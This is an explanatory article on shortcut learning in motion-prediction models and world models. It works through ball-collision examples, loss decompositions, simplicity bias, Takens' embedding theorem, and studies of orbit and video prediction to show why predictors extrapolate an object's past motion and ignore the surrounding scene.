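# Shortcut learning in physical prediction: models that extrapolate an object's past motion and ignore the rest of the scene

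## Predicting motion from an object's past and from its surroundings

A ball, A, rolls across a smooth table at one metre per second. A second ball, B, of the same mass sits still half a metre ahead. One way to predict where A will be a second from now is to continue its current motion, which puts it a metre further on, past the spot where B was. Another is to take B into account. A hits B after half a second and, leaving friction and spin aside, passes on its speed and stops, while B rolls away. The second prediction is right, but the two methods agree when B is absent, and most objects have nothing in their way most of the time.

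Machine-learning models that forecast motion can learn to extrapolate an object's past motion and ignore its surroundings, even when their input contains everything needed to take the surroundings into account. This is a case of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by using a simpler rule than its designers intended. It is a practical concern because engineers want to use such forecasts to steer cars and robots, where the rare moments of contact or near-contact matter most.

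### The task and its vocabulary

A *predictor*, here, is a learned model that takes the observed past of a scene and outputs future positions, states or video frames. Pick one object, i, and a present moment, t. Three letters then cover the problem:

- Y is the object's future, for instance its next n positions, p(t+1) to p(t+n).
- H is the object's own history over the *history window*, the stretch of past observations that the predictor receives.
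- S is the rest of the scene: the histories of the other objects, plus any walls, lanes or traffic lights in the input.

The predictor has to learn P(Y | H, S), the probability of each possible future Y given the object's past H and its surroundings S. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) frames forecasting for pedestrians, vehicles and basketball players in essentially this way. H and Y cover short periods. In the pedestrian benchmarks used in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019), H is eight positions over 3.2 seconds and Y is the twelve positions over the next 4.8 seconds.

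An object's *self-dynamics* is the part of Y that follows from its own past motion. For example, a rolling ball keeps rolling, and a thrown ball keeps falling along its curve. The simplest model of self-dynamics is the constant-velocity model in the title of Schöller and colleagues' paper. It repeats the last observed step, Δ = p(t) − p(t−1), so the forecast for k steps ahead is p(t) + kΔ, which uses no information about S.

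An *interaction* is any influence of one object on another's motion, such as a collision, a push, a magnetic attraction or a pedestrian stepping aside for another. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, explain why interactions need separate treatment. A function that maps one object's present state to its next state can be applied to each object in a scene as long as the objects don't interact. When they do, the function is insufficient because its input doesn't include the relationship between them. Battaglia and colleagues therefore first compute an effect from the states of both objects and the nature of their relation (the stiffness of a spring, say), then compute the affected object's next state from its present state and that effect. Watters, Tacchetti and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Interaction Networks*,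 used the same division on video and called the two parts a "self-dynamics net" and a "relation net".

Many current predictors are *world models*, which predict how an environment will evolve, often given an agent's actions. People use them for planning or reasoning. A recent survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), defines the term by a model's function rather than its architecture, so a video generator is a candidate if its output represents how a task environment changes over time. Some world models receive no actions. Liu and Chen (2026) study such models in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* and sort events by what a model needs to predict them. Free motion mainly requires position and velocity. A collision also requires sensitivity to contact. An occlusion, where one object passes behind another, requires the model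 to keep track of an object it temporarily cannot observe.

When the input is video, the system must first divide the picture into objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common method, in which a set of vectors called *object slots* compete over several rounds to account for the parts of an image, until each ideally represents one object. *Object-Centric Video Prediction via Decoupling of Object Dynamics and Interactions* (Villar-Corrales, Wahdan and Behnke, 2023) describes a model that predicts video by forecasting future slots from past ones. One processing step runs along each slot's own history, and another runs across all the slots of a single frame. In the notation above, H is one slot's past and S is the other slots.

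An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a scene with everything else held fixed. Taking ball B off the table is an intervention, and its *effect* on A is the difference between A's two futures. A travels half a metre with B there and a full metre without it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together. A predictor that only continues A's motion fails this requirement because it forecasts one metre in both cases. It therefore predicts that adding, moving or removing B or any other object has zero effect on A.

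### Shortcut learning in general

The standard account of shortcut learning in general is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to that of random guessing when the arrangement changes, because it learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

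At least three rules solve the original task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Tests on pictures from the same source can't distinguish these rules, because all three give the right answer on every picture. The difference appears only under *distribution shift*, when people use a model in situations that differ from those it trained on. The people who set the task intended shape to be the rule, but nothing in the training data indicates this.

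Extrapolation of past motion fits this account imperfectly, and the difference matters for what comes later. A star is still a star in any corner, and its location was an accident of how someone composed the pictures. A ball's velocity, however, is a cause of its future position, whatever table it is on, and a predictor that ignored velocity would perform very badly. (Pedestrians are a looser case, because their past steps are more evidence of where they want to go than a cause of it.) The shortcut feature in physical prediction is therefore causal and usually sufficient, but incomplete. The star network needs to replace location with something else, whereas the ball predictor needs to keep H and add S.

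The nearest parallel in Geirhos and colleagues' paper is texture. Image classifiers of that period relied heavily on surface texture and largely ignored shape, so they classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Texture is a real property of elephants, but the classifiers were wrong to treat it as the whole definition. Geirhos and colleagues call the general fault "excessive invariance", meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes in ways that should alter it.

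The star network also differs from a predictor that extrapolates in a second way. It makes no mistakes on ordinary test pictures, while the predictor makes a mistake on ordinary test data every time two objects meet. Those mistakes are too rare to show in an average. In the bouncing-ball simulations of Battaglia and colleagues, each ball took part in a collision on less than 1% of the time steps and moved in a straight line on all the others. Anyone looking for the shortcut can therefore find some evidence of it in the normal test set.

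A predictor f takes the *extrapolation shortcut* when its forecast for an object depends only on the object's past H, although the object's future also depends on its surroundings S. That is, f(H, S) = f(H, S′) for any two surroundings S and S′, while P(Y | H, S) and P(Y | H, S′) differ for some pairs. In practice this will be a matter of degree, with forecasts that shift only a little when a change in the surroundings should shift them a lot.

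Both halves of the definition are necessary. In "Drift", one of the systems Watters and colleagues simulated, there are no forces and the objects keep their initial velocities forever, so ignoring the other objects is correct. A version of their network without its relation net did almost exactly as well on Drift as the full network.

### Two other failures that look similar

Predictors can get interactions wrong in at least two other ways, and a phrase like "the model does not understand physics" does not distinguish between these errors. We can add a third ball, C, in a far corner of the table, where it cannot affect A within the second. The table below gives invented forecasts of how far A will travel, from one correct predictor and three faulty ones.

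| Predictor | All three balls present | B removed | C removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Ignores the other objects | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Relies on an irrelevant object | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.7 m |
| Gets the collision wrong | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |

The predictor that relies on an irrelevant object has, if anything, the opposite problem to extrapolation, because its output depends on too much of S. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in forecasting for self-driving cars. They call a road user non-causal if deleting it would leave the target's true path unchanged, and they had human labellers identify the road users that influenced the car. In one scene, they deleted only the road users that no labeller had picked, and a forecasting network then missed the right turn that the car actually took. Deleting those road users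 could not have changed the forecast of a network that ignored S.

An object can be irrelevant to another's motion at one moment and relevant the next. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) illustrates this with two billiard balls, which cannot influence each other's next state when they are far apart but do when they are about to collide. A list of all the objects that could ever interact would include nearly every pair in the scene, so it would give little help in deciding which ones matter now. A good predictor of one ball's motion has to be insensitive to the other ball while it is far away and very sensitive to it half a second before contact.

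In the last row of the table, the predictor responds to the right object but wrongly has A bounce back off B when A should stop. Generated videos contain many errors of this general kind. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), a study of physical realism in generated video, the failures are concentrated in scenes with impacts and irreversible changes. An object under a hydraulic press partly springs back into shape, a dropped plate stays whole, and pieces of cut food merge. Scenes with little interaction, such as a sunset or a slow pan around a static object, are generated well. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video models for robotics, lists contact between solids, the conservation of momentum and the impenetrability of objects among the things these models get wrong.

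One bad forecast is often not enough to identify the failure that produced it. If one ball passes straight through another in a generated video, the model may have ignored the second ball, or it may have taken the ball into account but modeled collisions between solid objects poorly. The table's columns distinguish these cases by comparing forecasts for scenes that differ in one object. The distinction also matters for fixing the model, because training that makes it more responsive to everything around an object might correct extrapolation but worsen reliance on irrelevant objects.

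### Where the problem has come up

Researchers in several fields have described the extrapolation shortcut, mostly without much reference to one another. In driving, *ChauffeurNet* (2018) warns that a network trained on recordings of human drivers may stop at a stop sign only if the car's past motion shows it already slowing down. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that models that predict another road user's motion from its past trajectory alone are fast and need little computation, but cannot capture interactions. A usual remedy is to give the network the neighbours' trajectories as well, though it may not learn to use them.

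Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal-JEPA*, a paper on object slots, that models "can easily fall back on object self-dynamics or exploit incidental correlations". The first of these shortcuts is extrapolating an object's past motion, and the second is relying on irrelevant cues.

In pedestrian forecasting, Schöller and colleagues found that the constant-velocity model could compete with neural networks. They suggested that either the networks were not using the extra information they received, or the information was less relevant than most people believed. Only the first would be a shortcut. If the people in a recording hardly influence one another, their world is close to Drift, and a network that ignores the neighbours has learned the right thing. To call its behaviour a fault, one has to show that the neighbours affected people's motion in those scenes, and a low average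 error is not evidence for or against that.

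## Why training rewards extrapolation

Training adjusts a predictor's parameters to lower its average loss on recorded examples, so it pushes the predictor to use the surroundings S only as far as doing so lowers that average. In scenes where objects rarely meet, the possible reduction is small and has an exact formula.

### What ignoring the scene costs

Suppose the loss is squared error, so that a forecast f costs (Y − f)² when the true outcome is Y. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is the mean of Y given everything the predictor has to go on. With the object's history H and the surroundings S, this is E[Y | H, S], the average of Y over all cases with that history and those surroundings. With H alone it is E[Y | H]. The expected loss of the second forecast exceeds that of the first by

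E[ Var( E[Y | H, S] | H ) ]

In the formula E[Var(E[Y | H, S] | H)], the inner term E[Y | H, S] is the best forecast for a predictor that sees the whole scene. The variance measures how much that forecast differs between scenes in which the object has the same history H but different surroundings S. The outer E averages this variance over all histories. The formula comes from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of Y given H into a part that remains even when S is known and a part that S explains. Every predictor's expected squared error includes the first part, and the error of a predictor that ignores S also includes the second.

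In the earlier example of balls A and B, the task is to predict how far A will travel in the next second. In 4% of cases, B lies in A's path as before, so A stops after half a metre. In the other 96%, nothing is in the way and A travels the full metre. A's past motion is the same in both cases, a steady roll at 1 m/s.

| Predictor | Forecast | Squared error without a collision | Squared error with a collision | Mean squared error |
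|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stays put" | 0 m | 1 m² | 0.25 m² | 0.97 m² |
| Constant velocity | 1 m | 0 | 0.25 m² | 0.01 m² |
| Best use of A's own history | 0.98 m | 0.0004 m² | 0.2304 m² | 0.0096 m² |
| Sees B | 1 m or 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best forecast from A's own history is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98 m, a distance that A never travels. Its mean squared error is 0.0096 m², which matches the formula. A predictor that sees B forecasts 1 m in 96% of cases and 0.5 m in 4%, and the variance of those forecasts is 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.5² = 0.0096 m². Forecasting 0.98 m instead of no movement removes 99% of the mean squared error without any information about B. The remaining root-mean-square error is only about 10 cm, but the forecast misses by 48 cm in every collision.

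The 4% figure is invented, but the pattern is realistic. Makansi and colleagues describe interactions between road users as sparse and brief but potentially crucial. In nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, most of the driving is straight ahead.

Many predictors output a probability for each possible future instead of a single position. Developers usually train these with log loss, so that the predictor pays −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The excess loss from ignoring S is then the conditional mutual information

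I(Y; S | H) = E[ log₂ ( P(Y | H, S) / P(Y | H) ) ]

Here P(Y | H, S) and P(Y | H) are the true probabilities of the outcome with and without knowledge of the surroundings, and the average is over all cases. The result is the number of bits of information S adds about Y when H is already known. In the example, the best own-history predictor gives 96% to 1 m and 4% to 0.5 m every time. Its loss is 0.06 bits when there is no collision and 4.64 bits when there is one, or 0.24 bits on average, whereas a predictor that takes B into account has zero loss. The own-history predictor is still perfectly calibrated, because A stops early exactly as often as predicted, so good calibration doesn't show that a predictor takes B into account.

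### Why self-dynamics come first

These formulas compare finished predictors, but training produces them step by step. A very small model is enough to show the order in which they emerge.

Let the forecast be a·v + c·s, where v is A's speed (always 1 here) and s is 1 if B is in the way and 0 otherwise. The weights a and c start at zero, and the right values are a = 1 and c = −0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the average loss with respect to that weight. At the start the slope is −1.96 for a and −0.04 for c, so a changes 49 times as fast. The slope for c also has the wrong sign, because all the forecasts are too short at first, including those for collisions, so training initially raises c when it should lower it. When a reaches 0.98, with c still near zero, the slope for a has vanished. The slope for c now has the right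 sign, but at 0.0384 it is about a fiftieth the size of the initial slope for a.

In this model, gradient descent eventually reaches the right answer, but the correction for B converges about 26 times more slowly than the weight on speed. A real network has a harder task because it must first learn to compute something like s from the positions and velocities of both balls. Until it has at least a rough version, there is no useful weight to adjust. The signal is also intermittent, because a random batch of 25 training examples contains no collision 36% of the time. Real recordings are also noisy, and if the recorded outcomes jitter by 10 cm, every predictor's mean squared error rises by 0.01 m², slightly more than taking B into account could reduce it.

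*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reviews work on networks whose initial weights are very small. During training, their loss tends to alternate between long plateaus and sharp drops, and the network computes a more complex function after each drop. A predictor that has learned to extrapolate an object's past motion may well be on such a plateau, which an engineer could mistake for the end of training. Formal results cover linear networks and some two-layer ones, but the general case for deeper networks is open.

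Networks with two kinds of input are a closer analogy to the choice between H and S. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) describes networks trained on pairs of inputs, such as a colour and a greyscale image of a digit. Many of these networks came to rely on one input and ignore the other. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) analyses networks that combine two sensors and shows that training first reaches a solution that uses only one of them. In a toy example, this was the sensor that lowered the loss less, so how much an input can lower the loss doesn't fully determine which input a network learns to use first. This probably matters little in motion prediction, because H is usually easier to use than S and also lowers the loss more.

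### Simplicity bias, and whether it lasts

The argument so far implies that a model will learn to extrapolate motion first and to use the rest of the scene later. Experiments on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules, suggest that the model may never learn to use the rest of the scene.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built classification tasks in which they controlled how complex each clue was. Each example consisted of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of them separated the two classes. For each of the others, the classes alternated in several bands along the number line, so a network needed several thresholds to use it. In the version most relevant here, they added noise to the simple number so that it gave the right class only 95% of the time, while each banded number always did. The networks reached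 about 95% accuracy on new examples. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple number, accuracy fell to chance (50%), so the networks had not learned to use the banded numbers at all. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple number, so the banded numbers weren't too hard for them. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

Accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98% and almost 100%. The networks had apparently memorised most of the cases where the simple number did not determine the answer. A large motion-prediction network might also memorise the collisions in its training set. Its loss on those examples would then disappear, so training would no longer push it to learn what a collision is.

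Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with both halves indicating the class. Standard image networks used only the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same task by analysing how the strongest components of a network's weights develop in training, and finds networks that do use the vehicle. Simplicity bias is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks, at least on this task.

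*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the answer from its "availability", roughly how easily a network can extract and use it, and finds that networks can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. Its analysis implies this bias in networks with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear kind, but not in linear networks, which is consistent with the two-weight model above reaching the right answer. The two properties aren't independent. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the correct label. An object's past motion is both more available and more predictive than the rest of the scene, because the network can read it off directly and it is nearly always right.

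*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks are biased toward patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these patterns just tend to be simple. The ball example can't separate this explanation from a bias toward simplicity itself, because free motion is both simple and common. If frequency is what matters, adding collisions to the training data should help a lot, whereas a strong bias toward simple functions could persist despite the change.

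The most useful account for present purposes comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, who put simplicity and predictive value into the same units. They treat training as an attempt to find the shortest description of the data. An ideal learner chooses the predictor p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each example using p instead of the true probabilities. The total number of bits includes L(p) once and D(p) for every example, so a more complex and more accurate predictor gives a smaller total once N is large enough.

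For the best predictor that uses only an object's own history, the excess loss D(p) is exactly I(Y; S | H). The ideal learner therefore starts to use the scene when N × I(Y; S | H), where N is the number of training examples, exceeds the extra description length of a predictor that handles interactions. Suppose, for illustration, that this extra length is 10,000 bits. At 0.24 bits per example, the learner switches at about 41,000 examples. If collisions occur in 0.4% of cases instead of 4%, it switches at about 266,000. These examples have to be independent, so overlapping clips from one long recording count for much less than the same number of independent clips.

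To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, which was the proper clue, or its colour, which was easier to use but unreliable. The researchers varied the size of the data set and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. Across all their variations of the task, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data.

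But more data didn't always help. In a second set of experiments, the images also carried small watermarks that predicted the answer only in the training environments. With moderate amounts of data, the networks relied on shape, but with more data they learned to rely on the watermarks instead. Similarly, a motion predictor that ignores other objects could, with more data, come to rely on irrelevant ones that happen to correlate with the outcome in its training scenes.

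It is uncertain how much of this transfers to dynamics. Shah and colleagues and Marty and colleagues used classification tasks in which a network could do well by replacing one clue with another. A predictor of motion has to keep using H and add a correction from S. Marty and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet cover clues that are each partly predictive and interact with one another. Nearly every physical scene has clues of this kind. The closest link to dynamics is a discussion in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which notes that deep transformers (the network type behind most current predictors) typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones, where an interaction is a joint dependence on several inputs. A collision is an interaction in this sense because its outcome depends jointly on the positions and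 velocities of both balls.

Shah and colleagues' experiments with a perfectly reliable simple clue probably apply least well to physical prediction. A network that uses such a clue has no error left to correct, whereas a predictor that ignores B makes a large error in every collision it hasn't memorised. Their experiments with a 95% reliable clue are a closer match. Makansi and colleagues found that forecasting models that ignored the neighbours on common benchmarks did use them to some extent on basketball recordings, where players react to one another constantly. This counts against the idea that networks get permanently stuck on simple rules, and is what one would expect if the reward for using S matters as much as the preference for simple rules.

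### When an object's own history encodes the others

In the collision example, A's history contains no information about B. But a force that acts continuously affects an object's past motion, so a predictor may be able to account for the force without looking at its source. A planet's past orbit, for example, reflects the pull of its star.

The general result is a theorem that Floris Takens proved in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (1981). He was studying fluid between two cylinders, the inner one rotating, and wanted to know what experimenters could learn about the whole flow by measuring one component of velocity at one fixed point. The theorem applies to a system whose complete state can be described by m numbers, changes smoothly and deterministically, and stays within a bounded region (a compact manifold, in the exact statement). If a single quantity y is measured at 2m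 + 1 successive moments, then for typical systems and typical choices of y, the list of readings is an embedding of the state, which means that different states always give different lists. The list therefore determines the complete state, including the parts that nobody measured.

*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) gives a common modern form, in which 2d + 1 readings are enough if the system settles onto a d-dimensional set of states. The dimension d can be much smaller than the number of variables.

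Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, drew out what this implies for prediction. In a deterministic system, if one variable influences another, information about the first is also present in the history of the second. An example in their *Supplementary Materials for Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012) makes this concrete. Two species have population sizes u and v, which follow

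u(t+1) = 3.9 u(t) [1 − u(t) − β v(t)]

v(t+1) = 3.7 v(t) [1 − v(t) − 0.2 u(t)]

The number β sets how strongly v affects u. Let β = 0.1, and suppose that u was 0.5 at the previous step and is 0.897 now. Solving the first equation for v with these values gives v = 0.4 at the previous step. The second equation then gives the current v, 0.74, and the first equation gives the next u, about 0.10. Two consecutive values of u are therefore enough to predict the next one exactly, without observing v. The prediction still fully accounts for v's influence, without which the next u would be 0.36.

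In this system I(Y; S | H) is zero for any history of two steps or more, so adding v to the input can't improve the forecast, even though v affects u. Sugihara and colleagues use this as an objection to Granger causality, a standard statistical test that counts one variable as a cause of another if including it improves prediction. Likewise, if giving a motion predictor the neighbours' positions doesn't make it more accurate, the neighbours may still influence the motion.

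The theorem has limits in physical scenes, and the most important one here concerns contact. Recovering v in the example requires dividing by β, which is impossible if β is zero. The same problem arises before balls A and B collide. B exerts no force on A until they touch, so no length of A's history will reveal that B is there. Weak influences are nearly as hard to recover when there is noise. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the current reading of u becomes an error of 0.05 in the recovered value of v. *LETS Forecast* (2025), which applies the theorem to forecasting, lists zero noise among its assumptions. Random influences pose a different problem. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) points out that a random outside driver carries information found nowhere else, so the model has to receive it as an input. A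 person who pushes a ball at unpredictable moments is such a driver.

The history needed can also be long. Three balls that slide on a table, joined by springs to one another and to fixed points, have a state of 12 numbers (two for position and two for velocity per ball), so the theorem guarantees that 25 readings of one coordinate are enough in typical cases. Fewer sometimes suffice, as the two species show. The pedestrian benchmarks mentioned earlier provide eight positions. Forecasters still use the method where its conditions hold only roughly. *ASTEROID* (2026), for instance, uses it to predict the coordinates of atoms in molecules.

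Even where H contains information about the other objects, a network may not learn to extract it. Inferring the other objects from one object's path can be more complicated than reading their positions from S, which makes it less favored in Marty and colleagues' account. But a longer history tends to weaken the reward for using S. When the full scene determines the future exactly, I(Y; S | H) is the uncertainty about Y that remains given H, and extending H can reduce it but never increase it. Nam and colleagues instead hide part of an object's past during training, so the predictor has to infer the hidden part from the other objects.

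Where I(Y; S | H) is zero, ignoring the scene is optimal on that data, and collecting more of the same data won't change this. It can be zero because the objects don't affect one another, as in the force-free Drift simulations, because H already encodes their influence, as with the two species, or because the surroundings never vary. If B lay half a metre ahead of A in every training example, "0.5 m" would always be right, and training would not reward a predictor for checking whether B was there.

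In both the two-species example and the example where B is always present, the own-history forecast is accurate only while the link between H and S stays as it was in training. If B is removed, A rolls a full metre instead of half a metre. If half of the second species is removed just after the latest reading, v is 0.37 instead of 0.74 and the next value of u is 0.23, but the forecast from u's own history is still 0.10.

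## How extrapolation fails when conditions change

A predictor that ignores an object's surroundings still depends on them indirectly, because its forecasts average over whatever surrounded the objects in its training data. The distribution it learns is

P(Y | H) = Σ P(Y | H, S) × P(S | H)

where the sum runs over all possible surroundings S. The first factor, P(Y | H, S), is the physics: what happens to an object with this history in these surroundings. The second, P(S | H), is how often each arrangement accompanies that history, which depends on such things as how crowded the table is. A change in either factor can make the own-history forecast wrong without leaving any sign in H. A predictor that has learned P(Y | H, S) should, in principle, only suffer when the physics changes.

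### Changes to the scene and changes to the physics

In the two-ball example, the best own-history predictor forecasts that A will travel 0.98 m, because B blocked the way in 4% of the training cases. Suppose B is then put in the way half the time. The physics and A's history stay the same, but P(S | H) changes. The predictor still forecasts 0.98 m, which is off by 2 cm in half of the cases and by 48 cm in the other half. Its mean squared error is 0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.2304 = 0.1154 m², about twelve times the earlier 0.0096 m².

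The version that outputs probabilities also gets worse, because it still gives a collision a 4% chance. It is no longer calibrated, and its average log loss rises from 0.24 bits to 2.35. Retraining on the new mixture would fix less than half the problem. The best forecast from A's history alone would become 0.75 m, which is wrong by 25 cm every time, for a mean squared error of 0.0625 m².

The table below adds two more changes. It compares the 0.98 m forecast with those of a second predictor, which learned from the original scenes that A stops when it reaches B.

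| Test conditions | What changed | Error of the 0.98 m forecast | Error of "A stops at B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B blocks the way in 4% of cases, as in training | Nothing | 0.0096 m² | 0 |
| B blocks the way in 50% of cases | P(S \| H) | 0.1154 m² | 0 |
| 4% of cases, but B is 0.2 m ahead | P(S \| H) | 0.0247 m² | 0 |
| 4% of cases, but B is three times as heavy | P(Y \| H, S) | 0.0217 m² | 0.0025 m² |

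In the last row, A bounces back off the heavier ball at half its speed and ends up 0.25 m from its starting point. Both predictors get this wrong. If B's mass were part of the input, this would technically be a change in P(S | H), but a predictor trained only on balls of equal mass could not have learned how mass affects a collision. A failure after a change of mass is therefore weak evidence that a predictor ignores other objects, much weaker than a failure after a change in how often the balls meet.

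Adding objects has mostly the same effect as raising the collision rate. If each of ten balls had an independent 4% chance of blocking A's path, at least one would block it about a third of the time, and the error of the 0.98 m forecast would be about eight times its original value.

Unlike mass, friction can be inferred from A's past motion. On a rough table, A is already slowing down when the forecast begins, so a predictor could continue the slowing without using the rest of the scene. But a smooth table provides no examples of slowing from friction, so a predictor trained only on one will overshoot whether or not B is there.

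*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests of world models. A "mechanism shift" changes physical parameters such as mass. A "nuisance shift" reverses a training correlation between the outcome and something with no physical role, such as a pattern drawn into the image. A nuisance shift doesn't harm a predictor that uses only an object's past motion, so a model that fails under one is relying on irrelevant cues.

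### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network learns when an object's past motion reflects another body's influence, as a planet's orbit does. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The input listed the coordinates of every body at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the next entries. The simulator left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

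The network's forecasts for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from repeating the last known position.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a little new data) to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces a set of predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of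 them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The task was feasible, because symbolic regression recovered the correct law all five times from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where neither body's motion is negligible, and again failed to recover the law.

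*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the division of space into bins. The network started with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it never fully learned this. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from the network's internal representation of it had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions poorly will have difficulty computing a force that depends on distance.

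Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and varied the length of the history window. Their simulations had one planet and a sun fixed at the origin. They tested what each network had learned by using a linear formula to read physical quantities from its internal activity. With a window of two positions, they could read the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a window of 100 positions, R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses. Restricting the model to recent states does seem to change what it learns, although both quantities could still be read fairly well from both networks, and being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't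 prove that the network uses it. Networks with longer windows also made more accurate forecasts.

Continuing an ellipse is related to the extrapolation shortcut but not quite the same. The shortcut, as defined earlier, requires that the surroundings provide information about the future that the object's past motion doesn't. In these simulations the star's mass and position stay fixed throughout an orbit, so a long enough history determines the future and I(Y; S | H) is about zero. Continuing the curve becomes a problem only when the network has to predict the force or when the scene changes. If the star vanished halfway through an orbit, the planet would leave in a straight line, but a network that continues ellipses would still predict an orbit.

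The Newtonian network would probably do no better on this test. Its only input is the planet's own positions, which are enough to compute the force because the sun is always at the origin. It has learned a more local rule, but it hasn't learned to use information about other objects. A short window might still help in scenes where the other bodies vary and are part of the input, because H would then contain less indirect information about them.

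### Physical laws in video generation

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran an early test of whether video models generalise physical laws to new conditions. They trained models from scratch on simple simulated videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on, or a ball flying along a parabola. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest. The main comparison used between 30,000 and 3 million videos and models of up to 310 million parameters. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

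The results were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range. The largest of these models, trained on the most data, had an average speed error of 0.012 on the rolling ball, compared with 0.010 for the true videos, measured the same way. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

This failure differs from the extrapolation shortcut, though the two are easy to confuse. A lone ball rolling at constant speed has nothing to interact with, so a constant-velocity rule would have been exactly right at any speed, but the models had not learned that rule. When the history H fell outside the training data, they produced something close to their training examples instead. Models trained on speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 tended to speed up a slower ball. When the training set also contained mirror-image videos, the slow ball sometimes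 reversed direction. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation.

Their collision experiments were more encouraging. They left certain combinations of the two balls' initial speeds out of the training data, then tested the models on those combinations. Errors were small when the missing combinations were surrounded by ones in the training data, and large when they lay outside. The models could evidently use information about both balls, at least when interpolating between familiar cases. Every training video in this task showed a collision, so ignoring the other ball would have led to large errors in training.

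The third set of experiments tested new combinations of familiar objects. In each scene, a red ball and four objects from a set of eight types, such as bars, jars and other balls, fell and hit one another. Kang and colleagues kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
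|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest set already included every pairing of the eight types, so training on every pair was not enough for the model to handle a new group. A test on familiar combinations would not have revealed the problem. Greater variety largely solved it, but the number of videos also grew tenfold, so the experiment can't fully separate variety from quantity. More videos alone, however, had not improved predictions for the rolling ball. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

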